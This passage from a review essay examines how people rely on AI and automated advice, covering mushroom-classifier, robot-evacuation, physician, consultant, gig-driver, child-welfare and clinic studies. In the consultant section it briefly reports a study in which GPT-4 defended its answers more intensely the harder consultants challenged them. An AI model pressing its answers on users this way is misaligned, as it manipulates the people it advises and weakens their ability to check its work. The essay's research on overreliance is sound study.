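The average effect of an explanation therefore depends on which items the researchers choose. Suppose that explanations raise accuracy by 15 percentage points on items where they point the right way and lower it by 5 points on the rest. If three-quarters of the items are of the helpful kind, the average effect is

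0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 5 = 10 points

If only a quarter are, it is

0.25 × 15 − 0.75 × 5 = 0 points

The researchers deliberately included both kinds. Their results show that explanations can help, but how much they would help in a real forest would depend on how often the app's explanations point users toward the right decision there.

### What an imaginary poisoning leaves out

Leichtmann and colleagues call mushroom picking a "high-risk" task, but the risk was fictional. Nobody ate the stew, so the worst possible outcome was a bad result in a game. In the terms Jacovi and colleagues used for datasets, only the task, not the participant, crosses the vulnerability boundary.

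Real danger would change which decision is best. By the rule from the film experiments, with γ as the value of an edible mushroom and β as the cost of eating a poisonous one, a person should pick a mushroom only if the probability that it is edible is greater than

β / (γ + β)

If a good pick in a game gains as much as a bad pick loses, a player should pick a mushroom when it is more than 50 percent likely to be edible. In a forest, if an edible mushroom is worth $5 and a poisoning costs the equivalent of $100,000, that threshold rises to about 99.995 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure a mushroom is edible should therefore pick it in the game but not in the forest.

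For the same reason, the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of safety. It counts leaving an edible mushroom behind and picking a death cap as equal mistakes. A forager who follows a wrong "poisonous" verdict loses part of a meal, but following a wrong "edible" verdict could be fatal. The festival's instruction to avoid all inedible mushrooms encouraged caution, but visitors had little to fear if they ignored it.

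Photographs also leave out cues such as smell and texture, which a forager would have and which the researchers acknowledge are necessary for reliable identification. The studies are best read as tests of whether people can spot a classifier's mistakes from pictures. They provide little evidence of how much risk people would accept on an app's advice.

### A robot in a smoke-filled hallway

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) wanted participants to make their decision in what seemed to be real danger. Georgia Tech, where the experiment took place, describes the procedure in *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* The volunteers, mostly students, did not know the study's real purpose. They followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article.

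A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It went straight to the conference room for some participants, but for others it first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Once the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot, now lit up, pointing with its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could follow its directions or leave through the marked door they had come in by.

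The main experiment had 26 participants, 13 with the efficient robot and 13 with the one that got lost. All 26 followed the robot. The researchers had expected that participants who saw the robot get lost would ignore it.

They then tried more extreme failures with another 16 people. In one version, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette said in an interview published by WUSF (2016) that, across all versions, 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot and two stood beside it. The other three left through the marked emergency exit, according to R&D World.

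The result of 13 out of 13 is striking, but the group was small. If only 80 percent of people would follow a robot they had seen get lost, all 13 would still follow it about 5 percent of the time. And because everyone in both groups followed the robot, the experiment can't show whether its earlier mistakes weakened people's trust, since they may have trusted it less and followed it anyway.

It's also unclear whether following the robot was a mistake. The back door was a real exit, and the hallway participants had come in through was now full of smoke. Walking away from smoke towards an unfamiliar exit may be sensible, even on the advice of a robot that navigates poorly. Only the dark-room version clearly tested overreliance. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the experimenters, reports that this group had six participants.

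### Why they followed, and whether they believed in the fire

Participants told the researchers they trusted the robot. Most had been concentrating on the robot and hadn't noticed the exit sign, so many never weighed the robot's directions against it. The researchers suggest that people treated the robot as an authority figure in an emergency, when they had little time to think.

But according to the same slides, participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. Their ratings of their own confusion changed noticeably, so the smoke and alarm had some effect, but that doesn't show they were afraid. Some may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger and that the robot was still part of the study. The researchers had asked them to follow it a few minutes earlier, and following it again was the cooperative thing to do.

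Simulations of the same situation produced very different results. Wagner's 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a virtual evacuation in which online participants saw a robot either make mistakes or perform well before an emergency. The robot then led them to an exit, or robots along the route pointed the way. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction.

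| Virtual evacuation | Followed, no earlier mistake | Followed, earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads the way | 75% | 60% |
| Robot leads the way, crowd runs the other way | 45% | Under 12% |
| Robots point the way | 27% | 19% |
| Robots point the way, crowd runs the other way | 2% | 3% |

The robot in the smoke-filled hallway pointed with its arms, so the third row is probably the closest comparison. In the simulation, only 19 percent of people followed the robot after it made a mistake, compared with all 13 people in the building. An experimenter who had only the virtual results would have predicted that most people would ignore such a robot.

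Danger may not have caused the gap, because the two experiments also differed in their participants and surroundings, and a machine standing in the hallway is harder to ignore than one on a screen. Robinette and colleagues could have tested the effect of danger by asking another group to leave the building with no smoke or alarm while the robot pointed to the back door. If everyone in that group had followed too, the staged fire would not explain the result. A group that faced the smoke without a robot would have shown how many people choose the back door on their own.

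A later experiment suggests that the high rate was not a fluke. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm while 112 unsuspecting people were taking part in a study with robots. A robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28 percent followed. Wagner worked on both experiments, so this isn't an independent replication, and the same doubt remains about whether people were afraid or just cooperative.

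### The ethics and limits of deception

The 2016 participants received $10 and did not know there would be an emergency. An ethics board approved the experiment, and the university's fire safety office helped with it. The basic objection remains that people can't give informed consent to a frightening experience if the experiment depends on their not expecting it.

Participants could also get hurt. Wagner points out that someone who panics in a false emergency is at risk, while an emergency that convinces nobody produces data of doubtful value. Making the alarm more convincing improves the data but increases the risk of panic. Someone who has been through a fake fire might also respond more slowly to a real alarm.

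Despite this ethical problem, the researchers in the 2016 experiment deceived participants about the purpose of the study, and they may not have convinced them that they were in danger. The experiment still showed that people behave differently in a real building than in a simulation, which nobody could have learned from simulations alone.

Deception also yields little data. A false alarm works only once per person, so the main experiment produced 26 decisions. At the festival, 328 visitors judged ten mushrooms each, producing 3,280 decisions. With one decision per person, researchers can't calculate how often each participant accepts good advice and rejects bad advice. They also have to work fast, because news of a fake fire spreads quickly around a university. Wagner recommends finishing within a few days and nights.

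Researchers can remove the doubt about whether people believe the danger is real by not telling them that they are in an experiment. Wagner's slides describe a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door shortly after they had received a security warning. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. These students had no reason to think that a laboratory was keeping them safe, but they had not agreed to take part in research and had no chance to refuse.

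Virtual reality requires less deception. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which participants meet a real robot, then put on a headset and see a virtual copy of the same room. The virtual robot gives them a tour of some university buildings and gets lost twice. Then a fire breaks out or a gunman enters, and the robot leads them away from clearly marked exits.

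The design addresses two weaknesses of the 2016 experiment. Before the emergency, the robot tells participants that they may leave by any exit and has them choose one, so they know they don't have to follow the robot. The headset tracks their eyes, so the researchers can check whether they noticed the exit signs. The researchers also plan to measure pupil size and grip strength as signs of fear.

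Wagner and colleagues intend to compare the results with physical experiments, and Wagner's review recommends using simulations to select the few questions worth testing in a staged emergency. The comparison is necessary because people in a headset may feel their hearts race while knowing that the fire can't burn them. If they follow the robot, they may be doing so because they have nothing to lose by seeing where it goes.

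## Physicians and consultants given flawed AI advice

Most participants so far have been lay people doing tasks they had no training for. Experimenters can study more realistic decisions by recruiting professionals and giving them problems from their own work, while still controlling where the AI goes wrong. Researchers have done this with physicians diagnosing written cases and with management consultants advising a fictional company.

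### Six patients on paper

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial measuring how much wrong advice from a language model harms physicians' diagnoses, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all physicians registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically.

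Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o available alongside conventional references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Using the AI was optional, but about 70 percent of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

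The trial's registry entry, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their top diagnosis and up to three next steps. They could earn partial credit, so a physician who accepted the AI's wrong diagnosis could still gain points for listing the correct diagnosis second. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

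| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the drop in the reasoning score on the flawed cases was twice the average drop, at 23 to 28 points, depending on whether the raw or the adjusted difference is used. If physicians who never consulted ChatGPT were also unaffected, the drop among the rest was 33 to 40 points. These estimates are rough because a physician who noticed one error may have started to doubt the sound advice too.

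The trial had no group without AI, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice. Suppose a physician would score 80 percent alone, 90 percent with right advice and 62 percent with wrong advice. The trial would show a drop of 28 points, although wrong advice would put the physician only 18 points below the unaided score. The benefit of right advice may have been small in this trial. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with a language model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, but that trial had different participants and cases.

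*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers again planted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each recommendation, this group saw a rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average judgment of three other language models. It scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

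Planted errors may make the traffic light look more useful than it would be in practice. The researchers invented these errors, so there was no particular reason for the three models to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, other models may make the same one, which could turn the light green.

### Skin conditions and a model's own mistakes

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a model's natural errors instead. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an answer from CORA, a system that looks up and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which makes more mistakes on such questions than GPT-5.

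Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians accepted 64.3 percent of useful corrections (RAIR) and resisted 64.6 percent of harmful ones (RSR), which Chanda and colleagues classify as appropriate reliance. But the physicians would have done better by accepting everything. Of 736 first answers, 521 were right, and CORA was wrong on 48 of those questions. The other 215 were wrong, and CORA was right on 171 of them. Therefore

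always following CORA: (521 − 48 + 171) / 736 = 87.5 percent

choosing perfectly: (521 + 171) / 736 = 94.0 percent

The RSR is also based on only 48 decisions, and its interval runs from 51 to 78 percent. An experimenter who plants errors in the advice can collect more such decisions from the same number of physicians.

The sources seem to have made wrong answers more convincing. Physicians kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they saw no support. However, they rated the sources after reading the answer, and someone who already believes an answer may be more willing to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues could have tested the sources' effect by showing the same answers with and without sources.

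A radiology experiment controlled the accuracy of AI advice without inventing any mistakes. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, the researchers gave ChatGPT-5 written descriptions of the images, and it was right 76 percent of the time. They gave the older ChatGPT-4o the images themselves, and it was right 27 percent of the time. The two versions may also have differed in the quality of their arguments.

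### A business case chosen to mislead GPT-4

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) for *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the study that introduced the term "jagged frontier". About half developed ideas for a new shoe, a task on which GPT-4 improved speed and quality. The other 373 worked on a case the researchers had designed to make GPT-4 fail.

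The researchers based the task on the kind of business case BCG uses in job interviews. Participants received a spreadsheet of a company's finances and notes from interviews with insiders, and had to tell the chief executive which of three brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but details in the interviews changed the answer. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the instructions and both files, it reached the wrong conclusion.

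The researchers tested and revised the case several times to get this result. One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, written by a member of the team, reports that it was hard to find a task on which consultants would consistently beat the AI.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and advice on using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
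| Quality of argument, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Because one group worked without AI, the experiment can show that access to GPT-4 made people worse. Of the consultants who would have been right alone, it misled at least

(84.5 − 70.6) / 84.5 = 16 percent

and at least 29 percent in the group that also received videos and documents on using the tool. The true figures are higher if GPT-4 corrected anyone who would otherwise have been wrong. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = .082), so it is weak evidence that the instruction did harm.

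Graders who had not been told the right answer found the notes written with AI more coherent and persuasive, including those that recommended the wrong brand. So a manager who judged the work by its reasoning would have had trouble spotting the mistakes.

Arguing with the chatbot to verify an answer may not help either. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who challenged GPT-4's answers to a business problem. The harder they pushed, the more intensely it defended its answers. The commentator Stephen Downes doubts that the problem had a correct answer, and one could ask the same about the brand case. But 84.5 percent of consultants without AI in that case made the recommendation the researchers considered correct, so the evidence probably favoured it, at least to people with BCG's training.

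The experiment used a single misleading case, and BCG acknowledges in its account that the researchers expected GPT-4 to mislead anyone who relied on it completely. As with planted errors, the results don't show how often people would be misled in practice. A newer model might also solve the case.

### Careers at stake

The consultants had more at stake than a few cents. Everyone who made an honest effort and performed above the bottom 5 percent received a recognition that counted towards their annual bonus. The researchers also arranged for supervisors to learn who was in the top 20 percent.

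But a wrong recommendation did not necessarily bring a penalty. About 105 of the 373 consultants were wrong, while the bottom 5 percent would be only 19 people. If BCG ranked these 373 separately from the consultants who worked on shoes, most of those who were wrong kept their recognition and lost only a chance of reaching the top fifth. The consultants may have cared more about their reputation with senior colleagues than about the bonus.

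### What expertise changes

Professionals know enough to catch errors in reasoning or medical fact, not just visible ones like the misidentified foods in the meal experiments. The unaided consultants and dermatologists were right most of the time, so experimenters could reasonably expect them to object to advice with such errors.

Knowledge reduces overreliance on AI advice but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right (79.7 and 82.3 percent), but wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy to 19.8 and 45.5 percent, respectively.

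Expertise may also be of little use when the error lies outside what the expert knows. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classed some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians had to discover the error from these patients' recoveries, which were no better than those of other patients. Despite their medical training, most continued to believe the AI, even in an experiment where the treatment helped nobody.

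Professional pride gives people a reason to check advice even when checking earns them nothing. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, most said that responsibility for decisions stayed with the physician. One said they would "never simply adopt" an AI's answer. Three admitted that AI output had come close to influencing them strongly, so such statements are better evidence of what physicians value than of what they do. Still, the idea that people check advice only when the pay justifies it describes online workers better than people who see a case as a test of their competence.

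Professionals also have work habits, such as looking up a drug or reading interview notes before opening a spreadsheet. Researchers can observe these habits only if the task allows them, as the physician trial did by permitting conventional references. An unfamiliar screen or a ban on normal tools would remove part of the reason to recruit professionals.

The drawback of studying professionals is that there are few of them. In the physician trial, 22 people each saw three cases with flawed advice, for a total of at most 66 decisions. Experimenters also need other experts to write errors that a physician would find plausible and to grade open-ended answers.

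### What a written case leaves out

A physician reading a written case can't question the patient and must work with facts someone else has collected. The participants in Pakistan proposed further tests but never saw the results. In a clinic, a test result might expose a wrong diagnosis before it did any harm. But physicians can also make mistakes in a clinic that they can't make with a written case. For example, a physician who starts with the AI's mistaken diagnosis may never ask the question that would have disproved it.

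Participants could not be sued for a mistake, and they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case without interruptions. *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* mentions fatigue during long shifts and diffusion of responsibility as reasons physicians might accept AI advice uncritically. The German trainees said that having no colleague nearby to ask made AI more useful and also made them more likely to accept its suggestions without checking. In a real clinic, fear of liability should make physicians more careful than they were in the trial, while fatigue should make them less careful, so the 14-point drop could overestimate or underestimate the effect there.

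Researchers can restore some of what is missing. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians received suggestions while they were still gathering information in a simulated consultation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* studied real consultations. It found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help and the notes of physicians who didn't, which suggests that the physicians were not simply copying its assessments. But comparing notes can't show whether they would have rejected a particular piece of wrong advice.

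### Planting mistakes at work

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting errors in the workplace. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI tool's advice worse and checks whether the user follows it. Many companies already run a similar test by sending staff fake scam emails. The procedure has five steps.

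1. Investigators decide what mistake to plant. It should not be obvious, but it must be serious enough that the user would have done better alone.
2. They assess the risk and choose between a drill during normal work, which is more realistic, and one in a training environment, which is safer.
3. They run the drill without announcing when it will happen.
4. They check whether it caused any harm, correct the damage and explain the drill to the user.
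5. They respond to overreliance, starting with a warning. If that fails, they can require a course, add safeguards to the work or, in extreme cases, remove the AI.

Researchers can write the mistakes themselves or instruct the model to make them. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to give a false but convincing answer to a question about a heart sound. The model's answer was a narrowed valve, but the correct answer was a hole between two chambers of the heart.

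The main example is an AI that drafts doctors' emails to patients. As a drill, about one draft in 1,000 would contain a planted medical error, and a doctor who tried to send it would fail. A doctor who sends 4,000 of these emails a year would face about four drills. Someone who misses a quarter of all errors would still have a 32 percent chance of passing all four. Someone who misses only a tenth would have a 34 percent chance of failing at least one. The drills would therefore measure a whole department's performance more reliably than any one doctor's.

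A planted error might reach a patient, so Hunter and colleagues suggest that the system should block outgoing emails during a drill and that doctors should be able to suspend drills when a message is urgent. Investigators should use a training environment when they can't be confident of stopping a mistake in time, and they should never run a drill on a live nuclear command and control system.

The objection's strength depends on whether drills make doctors more careful. Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 AI-drafted emails a year, of which 100 contain a genuine medical error and another 100 a planted one. Doctors miss 30 percent of errors without drills and 20 percent with them. The drills then stop 10 genuine errors a year from reaching patients. Doctors also try to send 20 planted errors, and if the block on sending them fails 1 percent of the time, one reaches a patient every five years.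 If drills don't make doctors more careful, even one planted error reaching a patient is too many, because the drills prevent no genuine ones.

Hunter and colleagues describe, but did not run, an experiment to test whether drills work. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another with AI, and a third with the same AI plus one or two drills, each followed by feedback. If the third group did worse overall than the second, the drills might have made students too suspicious of good advice.

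Drills could also make employees anxious about being tricked, or lead them to use unmonitored chatbots instead. An employer can reduce the ethical problem by telling staff about the drills in advance, which the researchers who filled a hallway with smoke could not do. However, patients whose emails contain the errors would not have agreed to the drills, and staff who expect to be tested may check the AI more carefully than usual.

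## AI advice in real jobs, compared with the laboratory

Reliance drills would deliberately put errors into real work. Until organisations run them, researchers who study AI advice on the job can examine only the mistakes the system happens to make. However, they can observe people who know the work and have something to lose if it goes badly.

### Gig drivers deciding when to work

People who drive for companies such as Uber and DoorDash choose their own hours but can only guess how much each hour will pay. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers in four American cities a tool that recommended when to work. It averaged what drivers in the same city had recently earned in each hour of the week, then chose the best-paying hours within limits the driver had set. The researchers kept the method simple because they were studying how the tool presented uncertainty,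 not how well it predicted earnings.

Drivers received a schedule by email half an hour before they became available and answered a short survey at the end of the day. The trial required seven days of use within two weeks, and 33 of the 51 drivers completed it.

The drivers risked their own income, because following a bad recommendation could mean spending an evening waiting for orders. The researchers paid them up to $40 for completing the surveys, whether or not they followed the schedule, and repeatedly told them that following it was optional.

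Each driver saw one of four versions of the estimates, two of which showed a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings. Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a driver as relying on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey.

| What drivers saw | Trust before use | Trust during use | Daily reliance |
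|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly and hourly averages | 3.34 | 3.16 | 32% |
| Daily and hourly averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 60% |
| Weekly and hourly averages with ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 50% |
| The same ranges with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 59% |

The last two columns are model estimates for days on which earnings fell short, so the differences between rows matter more than the levels.

Ranges raised trust at first (p = .028), although Chen and colleagues had expected them to lower it by making errors more visible. The gain disappeared when the text described what "a driver" would earn instead of what "you" would earn. The two versions with the lowest trust during use had the highest reliance, perhaps because they gave drivers more realistic expectations. However, each version had only about 13 drivers, and the differences in reliance (p = .037 and .041) were the only clear ones among six comparisons,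 so they may be due to chance.

Drivers' reliance on the tool depended more on their experience with it than on their trust in it. Reliance was 21 percentage points higher when drivers felt they had earned at least as much as the tool had estimated (p = .003). After the researchers controlled for this, trust had no clear relation to reliance (p = .389). Such good days also raised trust at first, but in the fitted model this effect had disappeared by the fifth day. Drivers who lost trust may have left by then.

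The reliance measure is seriously flawed because it counts dropping out of the study as rejecting the tool. It also doesn't show whether drivers worked the recommended hours. In interviews, one driver reported earning 20 to 30 percent more and becoming keener to follow the schedule, while another abandoned it on a slow day. But a slow day doesn't prove the advice was wrong, since other hours might have been worse. Drivers learned only what they earned in the hours they worked, so the study can't measure overreliance.

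### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, they began seeing a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from public records. The tool flagged the highest-risk reports as "mandatory" investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline them.

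Some of the scores were wrong because a fault in the live system caused database queries to return zero for information that was on file. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score each call should have received and compared it with the one workers saw. They analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

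The fault created a natural experiment by accidentally producing differences that a researcher would otherwise have to create. Workers did not rely on the score alone, since they treated calls with the same displayed score differently. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the others.

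Workers also overrode wrong flags more often than correct ones. They investigated 66 percent of all the calls that the tool flagged as mandatory, but 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. The 66 percent includes the mistaken flags, so the gap between correct and wrong flags was somewhat wider than nine points.

Later decisions suggest that the workers' suspicions were well founded. Of the investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 percent of the others. Hotline workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls with correct scores.

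These comparisons show that workers used other information, but not how much a wrong score changed their decisions. Measuring that requires comparing calls with the same true score and different displayed scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for calls that should have carried a mandatory flag. Workers investigated these calls at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

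That result is hard to reconcile with the rise in the share of such calls that workers investigated, from 58 percent before the tool's introduction to 71 percent afterwards, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the tool. If the display influenced workers that much, a score that was far too low should have misled them. Perhaps the fault affected families with unusually long or alarming records, whom workers would have investigated anyway. The fault was not random, so the affected calls may have differed from the others in ways that nobody measured.

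De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers caught so many errors. The workers could still see the original records, including information that the model lacked because of the fault, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score may not do as well.

### When refusing good advice is not a mistake

At the hotline, a score was "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have calculated. Even a correctly calculated score may be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger, because the model predicts a different outcome. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, call the gap between the outcome a decision-maker cares about and the one an AI predicts "outcome measurement error".

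The Allegheny tool uses placement in foster care within two years as a stand-in for abuse and neglect, while workers are more concerned with a child's immediate safety. Suppose the tool correctly predicts that 100 children will not enter foster care, and a worker investigates ten of them because they are in danger now. Judging the worker's decisions by foster care placement would count ten rejections of good advice, even though the worker made no mistake about the children's safety.

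Judges face a similar conflict. An algorithm gives young defendants high risk scores because they are more likely to be rearrested, but judges may consider them less culpable and release them. A researcher who uses rearrest as the correct answer will classify those decisions as underreliance. The court system might then pressure judges to follow a tool designed for a different goal.

Past decisions also distort the record. If investigations prevented harm in certain families, the data show serious problems followed by good outcomes. A model trained on those data will underestimate the danger of leaving a similar family alone. Other outcomes are missing. Nobody knows whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid, so researchers can check a lending tool's advice only for approved applicants.

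The error can also hide overreliance. A worker who follows a low score and leaves a child in danger will appear to have relied appropriately if the child never enters foster care.

Laboratory tasks such as mazes largely avoid these problems because the participant and the AI are looking for the same answer. A low rate of underreliance in such a task is therefore a poor guide to how often professionals will reject a tool whose goal differs from theirs. Guerdan and colleagues recommend using more data from real decisions and testing whether people who override an AI disagree with its prediction or with its target.

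That test matters because anyone can defend a refusal to follow the algorithm by citing a goal it doesn't measure. Researchers could ask workers to record their reasons before the outcome is known, then check the decisions against several outcomes. The opened cases at the hotline are one such check, though they too reflect a person's judgment.

### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to review clinicians' notes during a visit. The tool, called AI Consult, shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice and red for a possible serious error. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but are free to ignore its advice.

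*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 52 clinicians to work with an AI decision support tool and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients over 12 weeks. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the tool and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent.

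The experts considered 91.8 percent of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, but judged just 28.4 percent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it to be justified. This suggests underreliance was common. Since clinicians rejected the advice outright in 232 cases and accepted it fully in 195, at least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved partial acceptance. Partial acceptance was the most common response in the clinics, but a laboratory task that offers only acceptance or rejection cannot record it.

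The trial is much less informative about overreliance. Only 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, too few to estimate precisely how often clinicians follow bad advice.

In an earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) measured what clinicians would have done without it. They ran the tool silently for clinicians in the comparison group, recording the alerts they would have received. They then calculated the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a serious warning unresolved. Some clinicians will correct a problem without any alert, so the silent version serves the same purpose as a group without AI in a laboratory.

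In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts had only slightly fewer visits still rated red at the end than clinicians who did not. The rate fell substantially after Penda introduced coaching and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. But the model's own assessment determines whether a visit stays red, so the rate measures how often clinicians' decisions met the model's criteria, not how often they were correct.

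### Who decides what the right answer was?

Laboratory experimenters usually know the right answer, but in a clinic, how well people appear to rely on advice can depend on who judges it. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 21 health workers at two Nigerian clinics across 660 visits. The workers wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan, much like participants in a two-stage laboratory task. A physician then examined and treated the same patient.

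The researchers had GPT-5 compare each recommendation with the physician's plan. By their figures, health workers were barely selective, following about 37 percent of the recommendations that would have brought their own plans closer to the physician's and 34 percent of those that would have moved them further away. The workers nevertheless reported that the AI had improved care in 95 percent of visits.

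Academic physicians compared health workers' written plans for 59 patients without knowing which plans had AI help. They found that AI feedback reduced the share of plans containing an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined those patients found a reduction of 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academics had more training, but they couldn't know what the health workers had failed to write down.

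Laboratory tests provided a more objective standard for three common conditions, and AI feedback did not significantly improve detection of any of them. The results also showed that the examining physicians were fallible, since they had not ordered tests for most of the patients who had anaemia.

When the correct answers are known, researchers can separate effects that are mixed together in these field studies. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, for example, physicians were worse at resisting wrong answers that a cited source seemed to support. But they also accepted 77 percent of useful corrections when they saw such support, compared with 34 percent when they did not.

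### Chance, time and consequences

The Kenyan trial assigned access to the AI at random, so it can estimate the effect of having the tool. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial cannot estimate the effect of wrong advice, because the AI's errors were not assigned at random. A laboratory experimenter can isolate the harm done by an error by giving two people the same case, one with right advice and one with wrong advice.

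Field studies can follow experienced workers for longer than laboratory studies usually do. Laboratory sessions usually last an hour or less (Coppock and Green, 2015), and most experiments on appropriate reliance have used novices. In Kenya, clinicians had time to learn from the alerts. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent over the earlier study, which suggests that clinicians had begun to avoid the errors before an alert appeared. But long studies lose participants, and the 18 drivers who did not finish may have found the scheduling tool less useful than those who stayed.

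In real jobs, the consequences of a decision also don't always fall on the person who makes it. Drivers lose their own earnings, but when a hotline worker follows a wrong score, a child may remain in danger or a family may face a needless investigation. Patients are harmed most by a clinician's mistake. Conscience and professional responsibility have to motivate hotline workers and clinicians, and it is doubtful that a laboratory bonus of a few cents can substitute for these motives.

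The Nigerian study involved real health workers and patients, but for ethical reasons the workers' plans never affected treatment. This protected patients from bad advice. It also meant that the workers faced no pressure from patients and knew their choices could do no harm.

Nobody could ethically have given the hotline random wrong scores, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, so the accidental fault offered a rare opportunity to study the effects of such errors. Withholding advice can also be ethically troubling. When AI Consult ran silently, it recorded possible serious errors without alerting the clinician. This is defensible while researchers don't know whether alerts help patients, but it becomes less so as evidence of a benefit accumulates.

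### The case for each setting

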